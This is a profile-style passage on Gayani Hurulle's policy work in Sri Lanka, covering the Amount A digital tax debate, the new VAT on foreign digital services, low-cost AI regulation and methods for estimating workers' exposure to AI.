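The main international proposal for direct taxes was Amount A, drawn up by the G20 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It would let countries where customers live tax a share of the largest multinationals' profits. Governments were expected to decide by the end of 2023 whether to sign the Amount A treaty. That September, LIRNEasia and the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, held a closed meeting for over 110 tax officials to discuss the options. Countries including India, Nepal and Pakistan had already introduced their own digital taxes, and the United Nations had another treaty model.

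Hurulle, Galpaya and the South Centre's Abdul Muheet Chowdhary organised the public debate at the global Internet Governance Forum on 11 October 2023. According to IGF's *Taxing Tech Titans* (2023), Galpaya moderated and Hurulle introduced the subject, arguing that countries needed some way to tax platforms that had become central to their economies. The debate was about whether countries in the Global South should sign by the end of the year, which would mean giving up the option of introducing their own digital taxes for another year.

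Supporters said the treaty offered certainty and lower costs for companies, which would face one set of rules instead of dozens. Victoria Hyde of the Asia Internet Coalition, which represents technology companies, spoke about the benefits of a uniform system. Another argument for the treaty was that a country whose tax authority could not run its own digital tax would at least get some revenue.

Opponents focused on the conditions for the treaty to take effect. At least 30 jurisdictions had to join, and together they had to host the parent companies of at least 60% of the multinationals covered. Few of those companies are based in the Global South, so the outcome depended on a handful of governments, above all the United States. A developing country might give up a year of its own tax revenue for a treaty that never took effect. This seems the better argument, at least about the deadline,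 because a signature from Sri Lanka or Nepal would have done very little to bring the treaty into force.

Before the session, 81% of the audience thought countries should explore ways to tax large technology multinationals, 6% disagreed and 13% were undecided. Afterwards, 39% favoured signing Amount A by the end of the year, 50% opposed it and 11% were undecided. The two polls used different questions, so they do not show whether the speakers changed anyone's mind. The session's published conclusions, which are not Hurulle's alone, were that the fate of Amount A was uncertain and that countries should not rule out taxes of their own.

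Two years later, in *The Taxation of the Digital Economy in Practice*, Quiñones, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) described Amount A as unlikely to be implemented and expected many more countries to introduce digital services taxes. The South Centre, which co-published the paper, has long been interested in alternatives to the OECD's proposal. National taxes also carry risks. India's levy on foreign digital companies raised about $480 million in 2021–22 but also led to a United States trade investigation, according to Daily FT's *Sri Lanka’s digital tax shift* (2025).

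### VAT on foreign digital services

Sri Lanka went ahead with VAT on digital services but repeatedly delayed its start. A bill in early 2025 set the date as April 2025, and the final law changed it to October. In September, the cabinet postponed the tax until April 2026. Sirimanne (2025), in *Sri Lanka Cabinet Defers Digital Service Tax to April 2026*, reported that foreign providers had asked for more time and that the government had discussed the matter with the IMF. The tax authority then announced another delay, to 1 July 2026. Industry analysts quoted in Daily FT's *VAT on digital services delayed again* (2026) complained that foreign companies had a 20% price advantage, counting a separate levy on local firms, and claimed that many local digital businesses had closed.

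Sri Lanka's *Value Added Tax (Amendment) Act, No. 14 of 2026* became law on 30 June, a day before the tax took effect. Foreign companies must register if they sell more than Rs 60 million of services a year to people in Sri Lanka through an electronic platform, or more than Rs 15 million in a quarter. A customer counts as being in Sri Lanka if at least two of four indicators place them there: their address, their bank, their payment card or other payment instrument, and their device's IP address. Online education and healthcare are exempt.

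The law settles two questions that Hurulle and Bamaramannage had raised in 2024. It defines the services it covers very broadly, and it makes the foreign seller responsible for collecting the tax, whereas they had suggested that local banks might do it. *Digital VAT in Sri Lanka* (2026), an October column in the Daily FT, called the tax overdue but warned that smaller foreign companies probably would not register and that the authorities would struggle to pursue them. It recommended making app stores and online marketplaces responsible for the tax on what others sell through them.

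The column also objected that customers registered for VAT do not have to pay. The exemption makes little difference for most of these businesses, since they could have claimed the tax back. Banks and life insurers often can't, so exempting them costs the government money. The column concluded that households would bear the whole burden, but small businesses not registered for VAT will pay too. Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, has told Sri Lankan customers that it will add 18% to their bills unless they provide a VAT registration number, according to the Daily Mirror's *AWS to charge 18% VAT on unregistered Sri Lankan customers*.

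## AI, jobs and regulation in Sri Lanka

Hurulle's public statements on AI are few and mostly concern work. In an Echelon interview published on 24 May 2024, she discussed outsourcing, the new jobs AI might create and the difficulty of regulating it. In February 2026 she gave a talk on how researchers estimate AI's effects on jobs and co-wrote a policy note on the same subject. She then moderated panels in June and September that dealt partly or wholly with AI.

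### Outsourced work and training data

Companies in rich countries have long cut costs by sending repetitive work abroad. Hurulle told Echelon that this work is now open to automation, which could threaten the parts of Sri Lanka's economy that depend on it. Companies send this work to Sri Lanka largely because wages there are low, which matters less once software can do the same task for even less.

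She also expected AI to create some jobs, such as making the datasets used to train AI models, which still takes human work. But she considered these jobs low in the value chain. Some also look vulnerable because, like the old jobs, they consist of repetitive tasks that companies outsource to save money. Hurulle wanted Sri Lanka to move into higher-value work, which would take investment, computing power and skilled people. The need for skilled people is a serious obstacle, since only 31% of people in the country could post information online without help in 2021.

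She did not estimate how many jobs Sri Lanka might lose or gain.

### The case for cheaper rules

Hurulle's argument about regulation takes up only a few sentences of the interview. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Large powers such as the European Union may set the standards for governing AI.
2. Enforcing rules of that kind takes money and skilled staff.
3. Sri Lanka may not have enough of either.
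4. Rules that nobody enforces give people little protection.
5. So Sri Lanka should look for rules that cost less to enforce and still work.

The fourth step is implicit, but the argument needs it. The first is plausible, since large states also dominated the negotiations over Amount A, the proposed tax treaty. More evidence would help the third, because Hurulle did not say what enforcement would cost or which agency would do it. Sri Lanka's record on data policy supports her. Her colleague Ashwini Natesan wrote in the Daily FT article *AI ambitions need a strong Data Governance foundation* that a proposed National Data Sharing Policy had been in draft for more than a decade. Given that delay, the government would probably struggle to run a European-style AI regulator.

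The obvious worry is that the rules will be cheap because they demand little of companies. If a bank's software wrongly refuses someone a loan, the applicant may have no right to an explanation and no legal claim under a voluntary code. A strict law would at least create the right, and a future government with more money could enforce it.

This is a good objection to weak rules, but it doesn't defeat Hurulle's argument, because a rule can be cheap for the state and still demanding for companies. The law could require the bank to record why it refused each loan and show the record to its existing regulator on request. Most of the cost would fall on the bank. It is unclear whether enough rules like this exist to cover the main risks. Hurulle has called for exploring such rules but has not publicly specified any.

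In December 2025 Merl Chandana, who leads LIRNEasia's work on data and algorithms, recommended a phased, "soft-law" approach, which relies on guidance and standards more than on new statutes. According to LIRNEasia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance is a concern Sri Lanka must address now* (2026), it would build on the constitution, the Personal Data Protection Act and consumer protection law. He argued that this suits Sri Lanka's present regulatory capacity better than a comprehensive AI law. He also wanted enforceable oversight, which partly answers the worry about protection. But a person refused a loan would have to rely on the older laws, which may not have been written with automated decisions in mind.

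Chandana and Natesan are LIRNEasia's main voices on AI governance. LIRNEasia's *Sri Lanka’s AI ambitions need a strong data governance foundation* (2026) describes Natesan's work on the data behind AI systems, including the use of personal and copyrighted material to train language models. Hurulle concentrates on jobs, which Galpaya has also given a talk about (LIRNEasia, 2026). Hurulle's interview, her policy note and the published accounts of her talks do not mention catastrophic risks from AI, such as people losing control of very capable systems, so they do not show what she thinks about such risks.

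### What Sri Lanka has done since 2024

Two months after the interview, Sri Lanka had a draft national AI strategy, the Ministry of Technology's *AI Sri Lanka 2028* (2024). Its status has been unclear since. The Daily FT column *Time for AI to make inroads in Sri Lanka* (November 2026) stated that the Cabinet approved the strategy in August 2024. But the ministry opened the draft for public consultation on 7 September 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Sri Lanka* (2024), so the Cabinet probably didn't approve a final policy. Chandana was still urging the government to formally adopt the strategy at the end of 2025, and Natesan still called it a draft in May 2026.

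The government has made more progress on deciding who should be in charge. In June 2025 it decided to move AI policy work from a committee at ICTA, its ICT agency, to two new bodies. GovTech would carry out projects, and a Digital Economy Authority would set policy. ICTA would lead until the new bodies were ready, according to *National AI Policy Development & Implementation to be Institutionalised within GovTech* (2025).

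The Authority needs a law, and in June 2026 the Cabinet ordered the drafting of a Digital Economy Bill. Xinhua's *Sri Lanka to draft digital economy bill to support digital transformation* (2026) reported that the new framework would cover policymaking, regulation and enforcement. It is also meant to support AI development, according to the Daily FT's *Cabinet directs Legal Draftsman to prepare Digital Economy Bill* (2026). An agency that must both promote and regulate an industry may find the two jobs hard to reconcile.

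At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, President Anura Kumara Dissanayake proposed that countries in the region develop common frameworks for evaluating AI and common security tools, according to the Daily FT's *Anura in New Delhi pushes for regional AI strategy* (2026). This would be another way to save money, because countries that shared the cost of testing a system would each need fewer specialists. The proposal would fit Hurulle's conditions well, although she has not advocated it.

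None of this yet amounts to the kind of regulation she described. Giving the state more powers also carries risks. In the Daily FT's *Concerns on civil liberties, digitalisation, and AI* (2026), Sanjana Hattotuwa, who researches AI and human rights, raised concerns about several of the government's new laws.

### What AI exposure means

Hurulle gave her talk on 3 February 2026 at a session of FutureWORKS Asia, a network of 11 think tanks that LIRNEasia leads. She reviewed other people's methods for estimating AI exposure, which is how much of the work in an occupation or labour force AI could affect. She and Ekanayake also published the review that month as a policy note, *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (2026).

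An estimate typically starts with a list of the tasks or abilities that each occupation involves. Researchers score how well AI could handle each one and combine the scores into a figure for the occupation. They then use a labour force survey to see how many people work in each occupation, which gives a figure for the whole country. A mistake at any stage affects this national figure.

Researchers have meant different things by AI. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, they usually included a wide range of abilities, such as recognising images and playing video games. One study searched patents for terms such as "neural networks". Since ChatGPT's release, most researchers have concentrated on large language models, the type of system behind it. The findings of an older study and a newer one can therefore differ for the same job even if neither contains a mistake.

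Hurulle and Ekanayake cite an estimate by Dominski and Lee that language models could do about 50% of a customer service representative's tasks in late 2022 and about 80% two years later. Models have become much more capable since then, so the 80% figure is out of date.

Ekanayake reports that the session's other speaker, Ali Abboud of the American University of Beirut, pointed out that exposure does not show whether AI will help workers or replace them. If AI can draft the letters that make up 40% of a clerk's work, the clerk's exposure is 40% whether the employer uses the saved time to serve more customers or to cut staff.

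Abboud considered the two effects inseparable, because a more productive worker leaves less for others to do. That is true only if the amount of work stays about the same. If ten clerks process 1,000 insurance claims a week and AI doubles what each can handle, five clerks are enough. But if lower costs attract more customers and claims rise to 2,400, the office needs 12. The research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* notes that productivity gains have historically contributed to net job growth in this way. Some researchers separately measure complementarity, meaning how far AI is likely to support a worker, but employers' decisions and customers' demand still determine the outcome.

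### Surgeons, farmers and borrowed data

Much of the best-known research uses O*NET, an occupational database that the US Department of Labor funds. Most poorer countries classify workers by the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), whose codes have up to four digits, compared with up to eight in O*NET. The International Labour Organization (ILO) used a third source, Poland's national classification, for a 2025 study. Hurulle used the orthopaedic surgeon as her example in the talk. The figures below come from her note with Ekanayake.

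| | ISCO | Poland | O*NET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 436 | About 2,500 | About 900 |
| Tasks described | 3,123 | 29,753 | About 19,000 |
| Category for orthopaedic surgeons | Specialist medical practitioners | Specialists in general surgery | Orthopaedic surgeons |

Some invented scores show why this matters. Imagine 100 specialist doctors, all of whom have the same ISCO code:

| Specialist | Number of doctors | Exposure |
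|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 60 | 20% |
| Psychiatrist | 20 | 45% |
| Radiologist | 20 | 70% |

A researcher using ISCO has to give all of them one score. If that score is the simple average of the three specialties, 45%, surgeons look more than twice as exposed as they are, and radiologists look much less exposed than they are. A health ministry would then have no reason to plan for radiologists first. The simple average also overstates the exposure of the 100 doctors as a group, which is 35%. The researcher can't correct this with a labour force survey that records them all only as specialists.

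Extra detail may not help, however, if it describes work in another country. Hurulle and Ekanayake ask whether a paediatrician in the United States does the same job as one in a poorer Asian country, who may have more patients and less equipment. They think software engineers' work is more likely to be similar across countries than farmers' work, which depends heavily on local conditions and technology. This matters more for Sri Lanka than the problem with surgeons, because the country has far more farmers. ISCO has the advantage of matching the categories most national statistical offices already use.

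Researchers also have to decide who or what assigns the scores. Early studies relied on people, including computer science students and workers recruited online. Many newer ones use a language model and have experts check its answers, while Dominski and Lee used models alone. They found that interior designers were among the 40 occupations with the largest increase in exposure when scored by Anthropic's Claude, but not when scored by ChatGPT. Two researchers following the same method could therefore reach different conclusions about a job because they chose different models.

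Abboud presented a method that he and his colleagues are developing for South-West Asia and North Africa to rely less on American data. The SWANA Future of Work Hub's *Contextualized AI Job Exposure Index* (2026) describes a survey in which regional experts judge how well nine AI abilities can replicate 52 human skills. That makes 468 questions, so each expert answers only a random selection. The team then uses job advertisements to work out which skills each occupation needs.

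Abboud acknowledged that advertisements over-represent some countries and sectors, and that experts may be too optimistic about how quickly employers will adopt AI. His team still expects to produce a reasonable lower bound for exposure. Optimistic experts would push the estimate up, however, so the lower-bound claim depends on how well the team's planned focus groups correct for that optimism.

### Estimates for Sri Lanka

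In June 2026 Sri Lanka's labour minister, Anil Jayantha Fernando, told an international conference that about 22.8% of the country's workers were exposed to generative AI. The Institute of Policy Studies, a Sri Lankan research body, produced the figure using ILO methods, according to the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka faces AI shake-up as 22.8% of jobs exposed*. An analysis in The Morning applied ILO scores to Sri Lanka's 2023 labour force survey. It noted that researchers had originally assigned those scores to workers in Poland, and described its own results as only indicative.

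The World Bank found in October 2025 that Sri Lanka and Bhutan had the highest exposure to AI in South Asia, as Ada Derana's *Sri Lanka leads South Asia in AI job growth* (2025) reported. The Bank's researchers used scores derived from O*NET, which describes American jobs, while another set of estimates for Sri Lanka relies on descriptions of Polish jobs.

The World Bank's ranking is probably more reliable than the 22.8%. It applies the same scores to every country, so some of the errors should cancel out in the ranking, but not in the 22.8%. Sri Lanka's relatively educated workforce is a plausible reason for its position. The 22.8% is the share of workers AI could affect, not a forecast of how many will lose their jobs.

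Hurulle and Ekanayake recommend that national statistical offices collect data on what people in each occupation actually do. Since this is expensive, they suggest starting with studies of a few industries and comparing the results with O*NET. They also want research on whether employers adopt AI at all, which can depend on contracts, infrastructure, access to capital and attitudes to risk. They note that less than a decade ago, influential forecasts found that a substantial share of American occupations was susceptible to computerisation, but the effects on jobs were more uneven.

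### The 2026 panels

On 24 June 2026 Hurulle moderated a session on AI and jobs and gave a presentation at CATALYZE, a conference that the UN Global Compact's Sri Lankan network held for businesses and their partners. Ameresekere (2026) reports in *LIRNEasia Senior Research Manager Gayani Hurulle at CATALYZE 2026* that Hurulle described worries about technology taking jobs as long-standing and pointed out that AI is expected to affect women and young people disproportionately worldwide.

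Hurulle told Echelon in 2024 that only 30% to 35% of women in Sri Lanka were in the labour force, and she favoured remote and flexible work as a way to bring in more. If AI takes over much of the work that people can do online from home, fewer women could enter the labour force this way.

The organisers also polled the audience. Better efficiency was the workplace effect of AI that participants reported most often. Many had noticed changes in the number of vacancies for existing roles, and a smaller share had seen new AI-related jobs. On-the-job training was the most common way their organisations taught AI skills.

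These polls are weak evidence about Sri Lanka's labour market. People who attend a business conference are not a random sample of workers, and those who choose a session on AI may be unusually interested in it. Managers may notice efficiency before they notice what happens to the people they no longer hire. Ameresekere does not give percentages or the number of respondents, and a "change" in vacancies could mean more or fewer.

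Hurulle returned to AI and outsourcing when moderating a panel on the digital economy at Internet Governance Forum Sri Lanka on 23 September 2026. The panellists discussed AI's effects on the IT industry and on business process management, the back-office work that companies outsource. According to Ameresekere, they also discussed proposed changes to labour law, what these would mean for protecting workers, and new kinds of lending for people in less traditional work.
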